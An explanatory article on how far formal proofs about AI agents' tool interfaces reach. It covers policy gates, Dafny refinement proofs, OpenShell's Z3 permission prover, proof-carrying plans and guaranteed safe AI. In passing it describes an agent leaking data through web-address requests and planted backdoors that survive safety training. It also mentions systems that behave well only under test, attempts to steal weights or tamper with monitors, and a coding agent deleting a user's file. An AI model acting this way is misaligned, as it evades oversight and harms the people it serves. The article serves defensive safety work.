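# The gap between verified interfaces and the consequences actions have in the world

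## What is proved when an agent's tools are verified

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, search a database, run a command or move money. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise written statement on every possible input. In 2026 several research groups used formal verification to prove that every tool call an agent is allowed through obeys a fixed set of rules. Such a proof covers the calls but not their effects on other people's computers or on the decisions of whoever reads the agent's messages. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and whether a more ambitious kind of proof could cover those effects.

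### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. To act, it needs surrounding software that treats part of the text as an instruction and carries it out. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives these instructions a common form. In the July 2026 version, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a *tool schema*, a machine-readable declaration of its name, its arguments and, optionally, the type of result it returns. One sample tool, `get_weather`, requires one argument, a location, given as a string of text. The model outputs the tool's name with the argument "New York" and gets back a line of text with the temperature and sky conditions.

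The schema specifies the form of a call but not its effects. A tool definition may also include a plain-language description and annotations about the tool's behaviour, but these come from whoever offers the tool. The standard requires client software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A well-formed call is not necessarily permissible. A request to cancel a flight can have every field in order and still be wrong because the plane has already left. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) notes that permission may depend on the current state of a database, on earlier actions or on what the user has approved, none of which appears in a schema. Developers therefore place a *policy gate* between the model and its tools to admit or refuse each call before it runs. In LeanGuard, the host program intercepts the call, treats it as untrusted data and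 takes a snapshot of the real database, so the model cannot satisfy a rule just by claiming that the customer has agreed. The gate admits the call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no missing data prevents a rule from being evaluated. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) is a single function that takes a tool, its arguments and a store of facts, and returns ALLOW or BLOCK. Facts enter the store only from real tool results and the user's own messages.

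An admitted call goes to the tool's code, which is ordinary software and often somebody else's. That code contacts outside systems such as a mail server or a bank, and at the far end there are usually people. The whole path runs like this:

model output → typed call → policy gate → tool code → outside systems → people

Some developers add contracts, which list the resources each tool may read or change. The schemas, contracts and policies together form the *declared interface*, the complete written account of what the agent's actions can do.

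### What formal verification establishes

A test runs a program on some of its possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, discusses lean-zip, a file-compression program written by ten AI agents in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The agents proved, among other things, that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. Testing could not have established this, because there are too many possible files to try.

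The statement about compression is a *specification*, a precise statement that a proof shows a system satisfies. The *verifier*, here Lean, is the program or procedure that checks that the system satisfies the specification. The *trusted base* is the set of parts that the proof assumes are correct, typically the compiler, the hardware and the runtime (the support code a program needs while it runs).

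Nobody can predict what a language model will output, so people who verify a system containing one usually don't try to prove anything about the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the model as a procedure with an empty body, which may return any action of the declared type. The verifier then has to establish that the surrounding software obeys the policy for every one of those actions, so the result holds even if the model is broken or hostile. However, the specification can refer only to things that the software handles: the action, its arguments, the recorded state and the modelled effects.

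The guarantee is also conditional. LeanGuard's holds if the gate's observations match the real database and every consequential call passes through the gate. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a partly verified system for authorising agents' actions, lists tool declarations, the compiler and runtime, and hidden effects among the things outside its proofs. The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the best-known correctness proofs, and its *What the Proofs Assume* gives a similar list. The list includes about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as advertised. The proof that seL4 does not leak secrets covers only channels in the model, and it leaves out leaks through timing.

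Faults do turn up in these places. In the test that kirancodes.me describes, an AI agent ran lean-zip more than 105 million times on malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a crash in an unverified part of lean-zip. Lean's developers repaired the runtime in April 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026). In July they fixed a bug in the verifier itself that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement past Lean's innermost checker, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). These bugs could be fixed in software, and they take little away from the result for the verified code. The seL4 developers advise anyone who worries about their proof to worry about its listed assumptions before the proof checker.

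Even a perfect verifier would not show that the specification is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked an AI system to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became a provable but useless theorem.

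### An email tool with a proof

Suppose that a company gives an agent the tool `send_email(to, body)` and proves that `to` is always a company address. In symbols, the specification is:

for every call c that runs, if tool(c) = send_email, then to(c) ∈ A

where A is the set of addresses at the company's own domain. Assume that the proof is sound and the trusted base has no faults. The company wanted the rule because the agent reads confidential files and writes to staff about invoices, and it does not want the files to get out or the staff to come to grief. There are at least four ways in which this can still go wrong.

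The tool's code may copy each message to a third party. The gate checks the address in `to` and admits the call, and the code behind it then adds another recipient. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that an email tool called postmark-mcp leaked mail by blind copy from version 1.0.16 onwards. A log of the agent's calls would have looked normal. Koi, the security company that reported the leak, traced it to one added line of code.

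A permitted message can also mislead the colleague who receives it. For example, the agent might tell someone in accounts that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the money then goes to a fraudster. A forged invoice in the agent's inbox would be enough to cause this, without any malice on the agent's part. The rule would be hard to extend to false messages sent to the right address, because a gate can compare strings, but that doesn't establish which bank the supplier uses. Moon and Varshney put truthfulness and non-deception outside the scope of their method.

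An agent may come under pressure to send information out, either from its own task (a client needs the figures by noon) or from an attacker's planted instruction. The gate blocks email to the client's address. But the agent can also read public web pages, and it can send the figures to a site's owner by putting them, a line at a time, in the web addresses it requests. Each request is a permitted call, and the email rule doesn't cover web requests.

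Finally, the company address may be a mailing list that forwards to people outside the company. The agent and the tool both behave as usual in this case. An administrator might have added the outside members the day after the company finished its proof, and the proof would still be valid.

### From the specification to the requirement

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a general account of this gap in the 1990s, which led to a joint paper in 1997. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) starts from a machine, meaning a computer with its software, and the environment where it is installed. A *requirement* is a condition that people want to be true in the environment, whether or not anyone has formalised it. A *specification* concerns only the events and states that the machine and the environment share, because the software can't directly affect or detect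 anything else.

Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with their floor, but the software can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors in the shaft. Where the car stops also depends on two physical facts. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that stops the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch short, which is near enough. If wear in the machinery let the car run on for 12 inches, it would stop almost four inches too high, and the software would still have met its specification.

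Jackson writes the relation as E, S ⊢ R, with E for the environment. With W, for the world, in place of E, it reads:

**W, S ⊢ R**

In W, S ⊢ R, W is a set of assumptions about the world, S is the specification, and R is the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone, so if an argument for R needs a fact about the environment that W does not contain, W is incomplete. Program verification covers an earlier step that does not involve R. It establishes T, P ⊢ S, where T is the set of assumptions in the trusted base and P is the program.

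For the email agent the parts are these:

- **S:** Every `send_email` call that runs has a company address in `to`.
- **W1:** The tool's code delivers the message to the address in `to` and to nobody else.
- **W2:** Only employees read mail sent to a company address, and they do not pass it on outside.
- **W3:** The agent has no way of getting information out of the company other than `send_email`.
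- **W4:** Before an employee pays anyone on the strength of the agent's message, the employee checks the details with an independent source, and the check catches any error.
- **R:** No outsider receives confidential information through the agent, and no employee makes a harmful payment because of it.

The first half of R follows in three steps. S and W1 imply that each message goes to one company address. W2 implies that only employees read it there and that it stays inside the company. W3 implies that there is no other way out. Only W1 rules out the copying tool, only W2 rules out the mailing list, and only W3 rules out the web request. The second half of R depends entirely on W4, so the company could delete the address rule without making its payments any less safe.

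These assumptions need different kinds of support. The company could verify the tool's code and so turn most of W1 into another theorem. It could check W2 against its mail directory, but would have to keep checking. W3 depends on an inventory of everything the agent can reach. W4 is a claim about office habits, which the agent may well change. Colleagues who have had a hundred accurate messages from it will probably not ring the supplier about the next one. Jackson noted the general difficulty that W has to describe the environment as it will be with the machine in operation. Human habits are among the hardest things to predict.

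Some requirements cannot be captured in any specification of the machine. If a passenger asks for the sixth floor and gets out at the third, it would be sensible to cancel the request. Lift software cannot do this with conventional equipment, because nothing in the lift identifies which passenger pressed the button. A rule against misleading emails has the same problem, because the gate can check only the text of an email and has no facts to compare it with.

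Sankar and colleagues roughly measured the gap between a formal policy and the policy people had in mind. They formalised the part of the written rules for a set of simulated customer-service agents that a gate could enforce. With the gate in place, agents carried out no call that the formal policy forbade. A language model acting as judge still found a breach of the written rules in 5.6% of episodes, down from 9.7% without the gate. The judge makes mistakes and was one of the models under test, so these figures are approximate, but some of the remaining breaches are probably real.

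One response is to leave W to somebody else. In *What can we expect from program verification?*, Jackson (2006) recalls that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra regarded a specification as a firewall between the question of whether a program meets it and the question of whether anyone would want such a program. Jackson thought this separation too tidy for software that controls things in the world. People want traffic lights to produce orderly, safe traffic, which depends on how drivers and pedestrians behave, but the computer directly controls only the wires. Jackson suggested writing formal descriptions of the roads, sensors and traffic and applying verification tools to those too, while accepting that the descriptions would be imperfect.

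*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line for AI systems. It argues that without a *world model*, a mathematical description of how an agent's outputs change its environment, a verifier can deal only with specifications over inputs and outputs, whereas people often want a specification over inputs and outcomes. For the email agent, the input is the user's request together with any documents the agent reads, and the output is a call with an address and a body. S restricts the output, whatever the input. R is a condition on the outcome, which is who ends up reading the message and what they do about it. Under the paper's proposals, known as guaranteed safe AI, the verifier would also work with W, but W would still have to be true. A company that wrote W2 into its world model could prove the first half of R, given the other assumptions, even though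 the mailing list would still forward messages.

There are three main views of what to do about this. Moon and Varshney would verify the boundary, because they argue that the failures people most fear from agents, such as stolen model weights, irreversible payments and destroyed files, all have to cross it. Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the proof to a model of the world. The third view is that proofs can cover only symbols, and that only observation and experience can support a claim about what happens beyond them. The disagreement is over five questions: whether every effect passes through the declared interface; whether permitted actions add up to an acceptable result; whether a specification still holds when a capable system optimises against it; whether anyone can write down all the effects of an action; and whether a world model can be accurate enough to support a guarantee.

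## The case for verifying the boundary an agent acts through

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will behave well. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of the right response to, say, a colleague's question about an invoice. The software that carries out the model's tool calls is much easier to reason about, because people can read it, it may be only a few hundred lines long, and programmers have been proving things about such software for decades. Moon and Varshney argue for placing the safety guarantee in this software. A proof about the software holds for any model output, so it remains valid when a developer replaces the model with a more capable one.

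### Safeguards that depend on the model

The argument starts from the weakness of the alternatives. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and look inside the network for signs of trouble. These methods work only if the model has some property that nobody can verify, such as written reasoning that matches the computation behind its answer. In experiments that Moon and Varshney cite, bad behaviour planted in models survived standard safety training, and written reasoning was an unreliable guide to how a model had reached its answer. Protocols that assume a hostile model reduced the rate of successful attacks, but not to zero.

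A developer learns from a red-team exercise about the attacks the team tried. Safety training supports, at best, a claim about inputs like those in training. A proof about the surrounding software also covers actions that no tester would think of. Moon and Varshney liken this to fail-safes in other kinds of engineering. A reactor's control rods drop by gravity when active control fails, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the rise.

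Some companies have moved in the same direction without proving any theorems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a choice Microsoft faced with Azure SRE Agent, its agent for keeping cloud services running. Human review made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, while standing credentials preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the runtime around it.

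### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The empty procedure that stands for the model may return any value of the declared type, a convention verification researchers call *havoc*. If the type includes `send_email` with any string as the address, the proof must hold for every string.

The proof holds however capable the model is, because it covers every sequence of actions the model can take. A more capable model may find a more cunning sequence, but it has the same set of actions to choose from.

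The surrounding software appears as a *labelled transition system*, a description of all the steps it can take. The system has five parts:

(States, Actions, Events, start, →)

The states record what the software remembers, and the actions are the typed values that the model can output. The events are *boundary events*, modelled records of effects that leave the verified software, such as a file read or a network request. One state is the start. The arrow gives the possible steps, so that

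s —(a / e)→ s′

means that action a in state s may produce event e and leave the software in state s′. At least one step must exist for every state and action. A refusal therefore counts as a step too, one whose event has no outside effect.

A *trace* is a complete run, a sequence of states, actions and events that begins at the start and follows the arrow. The havoc traces are all the runs possible when nothing restricts the choice of actions.

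The policy is a condition on a single step, written Π(s, a, e, s′). For the company's email agent, Π could be the rule that if e is a message being sent to x, then x is a company address. If the model outputs a request to email a client outside the company, the software can respond with the no-effect event, which satisfies Π. If the software sent the message in even one state, that step would violate Π and the proof would fail.

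### The soundness theorem

Working software contains a lot of detail that has nothing to do with safety, so Moon and Varshney use two transition systems. One, M, is an abstract model simple enough to reason about directly. The other, I, follows the operation of the actual software. Each has its own version of the policy, Π_M and Π_I.

The proof has to connect the two. It uses a relation that pairs states of M with states of I, and another that pairs their events. I *refines* M if three conditions hold:

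- **R1.** The two starting states form a pair.
- **R2.** Take any paired states, and any step that I can make from its state under an action a. M can then make a step from its own state under the same action a, such that the two events form a pair and so do the two new states.
- **R3.** Whenever two steps match in this way and M's step satisfies Π_M, I's step satisfies Π_I.

R2 requires everything the software (I) does in response to an action to correspond to something M could have done in response to the same action.

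By the theorem, if every havoc trace of M satisfies Π_M at every step and I refines M, then every trace of I satisfies Π_I at every step, regardless of what chose the actions.

The proof starts from any run of I, with any sequence of actions. By R1, the starting states form a pair. By R2, M has a step that matches the first step of I and ends in a paired state, so R2 applies again to the second step, and so on along the run. This gives a run of M with the same actions. Havoc traces allow any actions, so this run is a havoc trace, and by the first premise each of its steps satisfies Π_M. By R3, each matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

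This is an ordinary proof by induction, and researchers had used the same pattern to verify distributed systems ten years earlier. Most of the work is proving the two premises for a particular piece of software, and Dafny checks both. Neither premise involves the model's training, intelligence or intentions.

### From modelled events to real effects

The theorem is about events in a model. Moon and Varshney add a corollary about the running agent. If every externally visible effect of the deployed software is represented by an event in I, then all those effects satisfy the policy. They call this condition *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that every outside effect an agent can cause passes through the verified interface.

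Dafny cannot check effect exclusivity, because it depends on the deployment. Direct Python calls, open network access, operating system bugs and hardware faults can all break it. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, which restricts the whole process from a lower layer of the system. They would not rely on the sandbox alone, since engineers audit sandboxes but do not usually prove them correct. Their example is Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let users gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

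On their account, a deployed system can fail in three ways. The refinement proof may fail, in which case Dafny rejects it; a real effect may bypass the modelled events; or the policy may not express what people intended.

The last two can both occur in the email agent. The hidden recipient breaks effect exclusivity because the model of the software contains one event but two messages are sent. With the leak through web addresses, every request may appear as an event, in which case the policy is at fault. Dafny would accept the proof in both cases.

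The trusted base is small by the standards of ordinary software and does not include the model. It contains the policy, the two pairing relations, effect exclusivity, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a little code that turns the model's raw output into typed actions.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimalist open-source framework for building agents. A developer defines an agent as a graph, and PocketFlow uses the action each node outputs to choose the next node. They verified this dispatch loop, whose interface has four action types. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside a chosen workspace directory, call only tools on an allowlist, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

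Dafny translated the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney then gave the Python version both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This test is some evidence, though not proof, that the translation preserved the rules.

Cost has been the usual objection to this kind of work. The trading firm Jane Street writes on its blog that for 25 years it thought formal methods weren't worth the expense outside special cases such as hardware, with seL4 as a leading example of how high the expense can be, but that it has since become interested. Moon and Varshney reduced the labour by having Claude models write the specification, the transition systems and the proof, and used Dafny to check the result. They tried this on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions.

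They also tested whether the model writing the safety property should see the agent's code, because a model that sees the code might just restate what it does as a safety rule. They ran each agent with and without an information barrier that hid the code while the model wrote the property, for four runs in total. Dafny accepted every final proof and took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

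Each specification had to pass three tests before the final check. The first checked that Dafny could parse and type-check it. The second removed the substance of the proof and checked that verification failed, because a specification that can be verified with an empty proof imposes no requirements. The third added a plausible error to the proof and checked that verification failed again.

One safety rule still had no effect. The document agent kept a list of the documents it had read, and its code allowed only approved documents onto the list. The template for safety rules had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the model treated reading a document as a tool call, so the allowlist rule applied to it. Without the barrier, the model left the tool-call field blank because the agent's code contained no matching calls. The rule that every recorded tool call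 must be on the allowlist was then true only because no calls were recorded, and it did not restrict documents. The specification still passed all three gates, and Dafny verified it.

The gates missed this because they test the proof as a whole, not each safety rule separately. The statement was true only because it applied to nothing, as with the mistranslated equation Tolmach and Klaus describe. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every rule applies to something that can occur.

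The demonstration is also small, with only four action types in PocketFlow. According to the paper, the real engineering test is an interface with dozens of types and more complicated dispatch rules. Nothing in the theorem prevents this, but each new type adds cases to the proof.

### Narrow tools and general shells

The strength of the guarantee depends on how much a single action can do. Suppose one of the action types is `run(command)`, which passes any text to the command line. The theorem still holds, but the event may record only that a command ran, in which case listing a directory and erasing it look the same. A rule against commands containing `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not help much, because a short Perl or Python script can delete files too.

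Moon and Varshney accept this. They write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", by which they mean that the proof can guarantee no more than the shell itself does. They propose designing narrower tools. For example, an agent that needs to rename files in one folder could have an action that does only that, so no sequence of its actions would delete a database.

Restricting coding agents to narrow tools makes them less useful, since much of their usefulness comes from being able to run whatever command a job needs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the shell. It also treats the model as untrusted, but it runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and applies the policy to the effects it observes, before any change becomes permanent. This adds the operating system's kernel and the tracing software to the trusted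 base.

### Proofs about permission changes

An agent with narrow permissions will eventually need a permission it lacks. A busy reviewer deciding whether to grant it may rely on the agent's own explanation of why the change is harmless. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces NVIDIA's use of formal methods on such changes in OpenShell, the company's sandbox software for agents. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks each outbound request against a policy, and for some kinds of traffic it can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service.

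The OpenShell prover analyzes the policy before the agent makes any requests. It translates the policy into logical formulas for Z3, a constraint solver, which looks for values of the unknowns that make a formula true or establishes that there are none. The guide *Policy Prover* describes the method as a search for any concrete values that satisfy a dangerous property.

A small query shows how this works. Suppose that an agent wants to upload the details of a software release to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At present it may use the program `curl` to fetch data from GitHub with GET requests. It asks for permission to send PUT requests as well, which can change things on the site. Leaving out ports and other details, the two policies are:

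Old(p, h, m): p = curl and h = api.github.com and m = GET

New(p, h, m): p = curl and h = api.github.com and (m = GET or m = PUT)

Here p is the program, h the host it contacts and m the method of the request. The question is whether the new policy admits anything that the old one did not:

Are there p, h and m such that New(p, h, m) is true and Old(p, h, m) is false?

New is true only if p is `curl` and h is GitHub's address. With those values, Old is false only if m is not GET, and PUT is the only such value New allows. The solver therefore finds a solution, which shows the reviewer that the change adds PUT requests to GitHub through `curl`. A sample finding in OpenShell's repository has this form. If no solution existed, that would prove that the change grants no new authority for any program, host or method in the model.

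A solver is unnecessary for a two-line policy but becomes useful when wildcards, port ranges and overlapping rules make the combined effect hard to see. Its output also gives the reviewer something to compare with the agent's account. The agent in the example described uploading release details, but a PUT request to GitHub can also merge a proposed change into a project's code, so a careful reviewer might restrict the permission further before granting it.

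The prover can also check for routes around a policy. In *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*, the developer zredlined (2026) writes that it checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write when the policy is meant to be read-only. For instance, a rule that allows only GET requests to GitHub may not stop the agent from uploading code with Git, because Git has its own protocol and the rule may not apply to it. The solver can find this route only if someone has specified what Git can do.

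Its answers are therefore proofs about a description of the sandbox, and the description has gaps. One OpenShell prototype for approving changes automatically did not yet model several features, including rules that deny access and controls on Model Context Protocol tools. The prototype failed closed on these, so a gap in the description could not lead to an automatic approval. Raman (2026) reports in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that the project is adopting Cedar, partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives an answer.

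Other large companies have similar tools. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a solver-based verifier for access policies that marks any result as inconclusive if it depends on a function the verifier cannot interpret. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*, Amazon Web Services examines AI agents' access controls with a system called Greenlight, which can check, among other things, whether particular data is reachable.

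### Plans that come with proofs

In a talk described in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes that an agent supply a proof with each piece of work. While he was preparing the slides, the coding agent Claude Code wiped one of his files with a Perl command. An agent with tools acts while it is still working out its answer, so a polite and accurate answer may arrive after the damage.

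Meijer's remedy is to take execution away from the agent. The agent writes its plan as a program, with a proof that the plan obeys a stated policy. A separate component carries out the plan only after a checker has verified the proof. Researchers developed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*. The recipient of a program does not have to trust whoever wrote it, because a mechanical check rejects false proofs.

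The write-up includes a small example in Lean. A plan can take three forms:

- `done(answer)` finishes with an answer.
- `readFile(path, next)` reads a file and passes its contents to `next`, which gives the rest of the plan.
- `removeFile(path, next)` deletes a file and continues.

The NoDeletion policy has two rules. Any `done` plan satisfies it. A `readFile` plan satisfies it if the rest of the plan satisfies it whatever the file contains. The policy has no rule for `removeFile`.

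Suppose the agent plans to read `LlvmBackend.kt`, the file that Meijer lost, and report how many characters it contains. The second rule requires a proof that the rest of the plan is acceptable whatever the file contains. The rest is a `done` plan, which is acceptable by the first rule, so the proof is complete. Malicious instructions hidden in the file would not invalidate the proof, because it covers every possible text. The agent can still write a plan that deletes the file, but it cannot prove that the plan satisfies NoDeletion.

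Because the checker receives the whole plan before the first action, it can also enforce rules about how the steps combine. Meijer mentions taint analysis, which traces whether data from a private source can reach a tool that sends information outside. The approach suits tasks the agent can plan in advance. An agent looking for a bug usually has to see one result before deciding what to try next, so it would probably have to submit a long series of short plans, each with its own proof.

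The proof also depends on the component that carries out the plan. AI Engineer points out that the plan would still satisfy NoDeletion if that component deleted a file while handling a `readFile` step. This design therefore raises the same issue of effect exclusivity. The example policy also lets the agent read any file, including those that should stay private.

### Which harms a boundary can stop

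Moon and Varshney claim that their method protects against stolen weights, irreversible payments, destroyed files, unauthorised network traffic, leaks of confidential data, changes to databases, and tampering with the systems that monitor or train the model. A model cannot copy its own weights to another computer without a connection to that computer, however well it has planned. If effect exclusivity holds and the policy forbids the connection, the copying cannot happen.

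Whether an action is unauthorised depends on the policy. A payment rule can limit the amount and require that the recipient be on an approved list, but it cannot normally establish that the supplier delivered the goods. A rule can restrict deletion to one folder without showing whether anybody still needs the files there. The method protects best against harmful actions that the agent never has a legitimate reason to perform, because the developer can leave them out of the interface.

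Moon and Varshney concede that a verified boundary does not prevent deception and manipulation, because a rule about actions and their arguments does not interpret the agent's words. Meijer says of an answer's safety, "That's not a mathematical property." Moon and Varshney would leave such harms to methods that work on the model, including statistical bounds on how often it produces bad output, and they acknowledge that a verified boundary is not a complete safety solution.

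The two groups of harms overlap, because the agent can get a person to do what it cannot. If the email agent misleads somebody in accounts into paying a fraudster, the money leaves through the employee's bank login, which is outside the agent's interface and so isn't covered by the proof. The boundary still makes the fraud harder, since the agent can't pay the fraudster directly and has to persuade someone who might notice that something is wrong.

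## The case for extending the proof to a model of the world

A proof could rule out a fraud that works through the employee in accounts only if it included a description of how employees respond to messages. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which would build descriptions of the world into proofs about AI systems in general. Their paper, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, brings together several existing research plans.

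### The three components

The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee depends on a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. The specification should express the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of including too much.

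The strongest form of the guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker form may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computation runs longer.

An appendix puts the definition in symbols. A *policy* π is the system's rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes that number or a range for it. The system is guaranteed safe if

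V(π, m) lies in the permissible set,

where the permissible set might be all probabilities of harm below one in 10,000.

The model returns a set of distributions because a single distribution can't express every kind of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is the kind a single probability can express, such as a 95% chance that an employee catches a false invoice. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty about the probability itself, as when the company can say only that the chance is between 50% and 95%.

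Suppose one in 1,000 of the email agent's messages gives false bank details, and the company will accept one harmful payment per 10,000 messages. If staff catch 95% of the false details, there is one harmful payment per 20,000 messages and the agent passes. If they catch only 50%, there is one per 2,000. The verifier has to allow for the worst case in the set, so the agent fails until the company improves it or learns more about its staff.

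The paper's examples of *world models* vary widely. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. For one that designs climate interventions, it is a model of the climate under each intervention. Engineers routinely write the kind of model needed for translation, but nobody has a climate model that would settle disputes about geoengineering.

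An alternative is to translate the AI system's own policy into a form people can read, and prove things about that. Dalrymple and colleagues think this might work in some areas, but point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. A model of the world may likewise be simpler than a policy for acting in it.

Proponents also expect world models to be wrong sometimes. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two did not match. The backup matters because switching the AI system off is not always safe, for instance when it is driving a car.

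### Why testing falls short

Even long and careful testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

A long record of good behaviour does support an estimate of how often a system will fail. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But conditions may change as human drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them. Similarly, the employees stop ringing suppliers after a hundred accurate messages. And a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

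Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but unlike steel, an AI system could look for weaknesses in the theory or behave differently once people trust it.

Like a test record, a guarantee based on a world model rests on assumptions about the future. Its advantage is that somebody has to write those assumptions down, so a regulator or a rival can challenge them.

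### Eight levels of specification

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier would need a specification of which outcomes to rule out. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying this from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it could be implemented. The right-hand column applies their levels to the email agent.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
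| 0 | None | The company installs the agent and hopes for the best |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Staff mark a sample of emails as safe or unsafe |
| 2 | Instructions in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A second language model applies the rule "send nothing confidential" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Every recipient has a company address |
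| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | No outsider receives text that a trained network classifies as confidential |
| 5 | Formal specifications that AI systems assemble from parts, with people auditing every part | An AI system drafts definitions of "outsider" and "confidential", and lawyers check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm to staff, customers and suppliers |
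| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same encoding would serve for any other agent |

Engineers already work at Level 3, for example when they prove that a robot will not collide with anything. Level 4 covers more of what the company cares about, but the logic then depends on a network's judgement of what is confidential, which nobody has verified. Level 7 looks unachievable, and the paper does not offer a way to achieve it.

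For Level 6, the paper sketches a definition of harm. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Sending a false email about bank details counts as harm if the default is that the supplier gets paid. The definition needs a value for every outcome and a default for every situation, and the paper calls adding it to a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

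A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what it means for a car's cameras to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every case, but the requirement that the car must not hit anyone is much easier to state.

A safety specification must also be one that a system can satisfy completely. "Make as much profit as possible" does not qualify, because there is always more profit to make, so the system would never have a reason to stop.

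The level depends on how much the specification covers, and even a modest specification can concern outcomes. For example, "No outsider reads the company's invoices" is a limited property, but proving it requires a world model that includes the mail servers and the mailing lists.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that because even a superintelligent machine cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, people should make dangerous actions impossible without a valid proof of safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, also signed the guaranteed safe AI paper, which helps to explain why critics tend to treat the two proposals as one.

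Tegmark and Omohundro would build this up in layers. Powerful AI systems would consist of proof-carrying code, like the plans in Meijer's proposal, and *provably compliant hardware* would run only such code. Secure chips in drones, laboratory machines and factories would check each action against a formal rule before the device carried it out, an arrangement they call a *provable contract*. Further contracts would set out how the rules could be changed, for instance by a vote.

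Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans. The chips in the data centre would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

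A better-known version of the DNA example is more modest. It describes synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", and the words come from Dalrymple and colleagues, who credit the idea to Tegmark and Omohundro. If L is a list of forbidden sequences, the rule for such a machine could be:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, s contains no member of L

A program can check this by comparing strings of letters. A proof of the rule would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or harmless fragments that somebody later joins. A proof that a molecule is safe for humans would cover those cases, but it would need a model of human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give that harder task as a separate example, with a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

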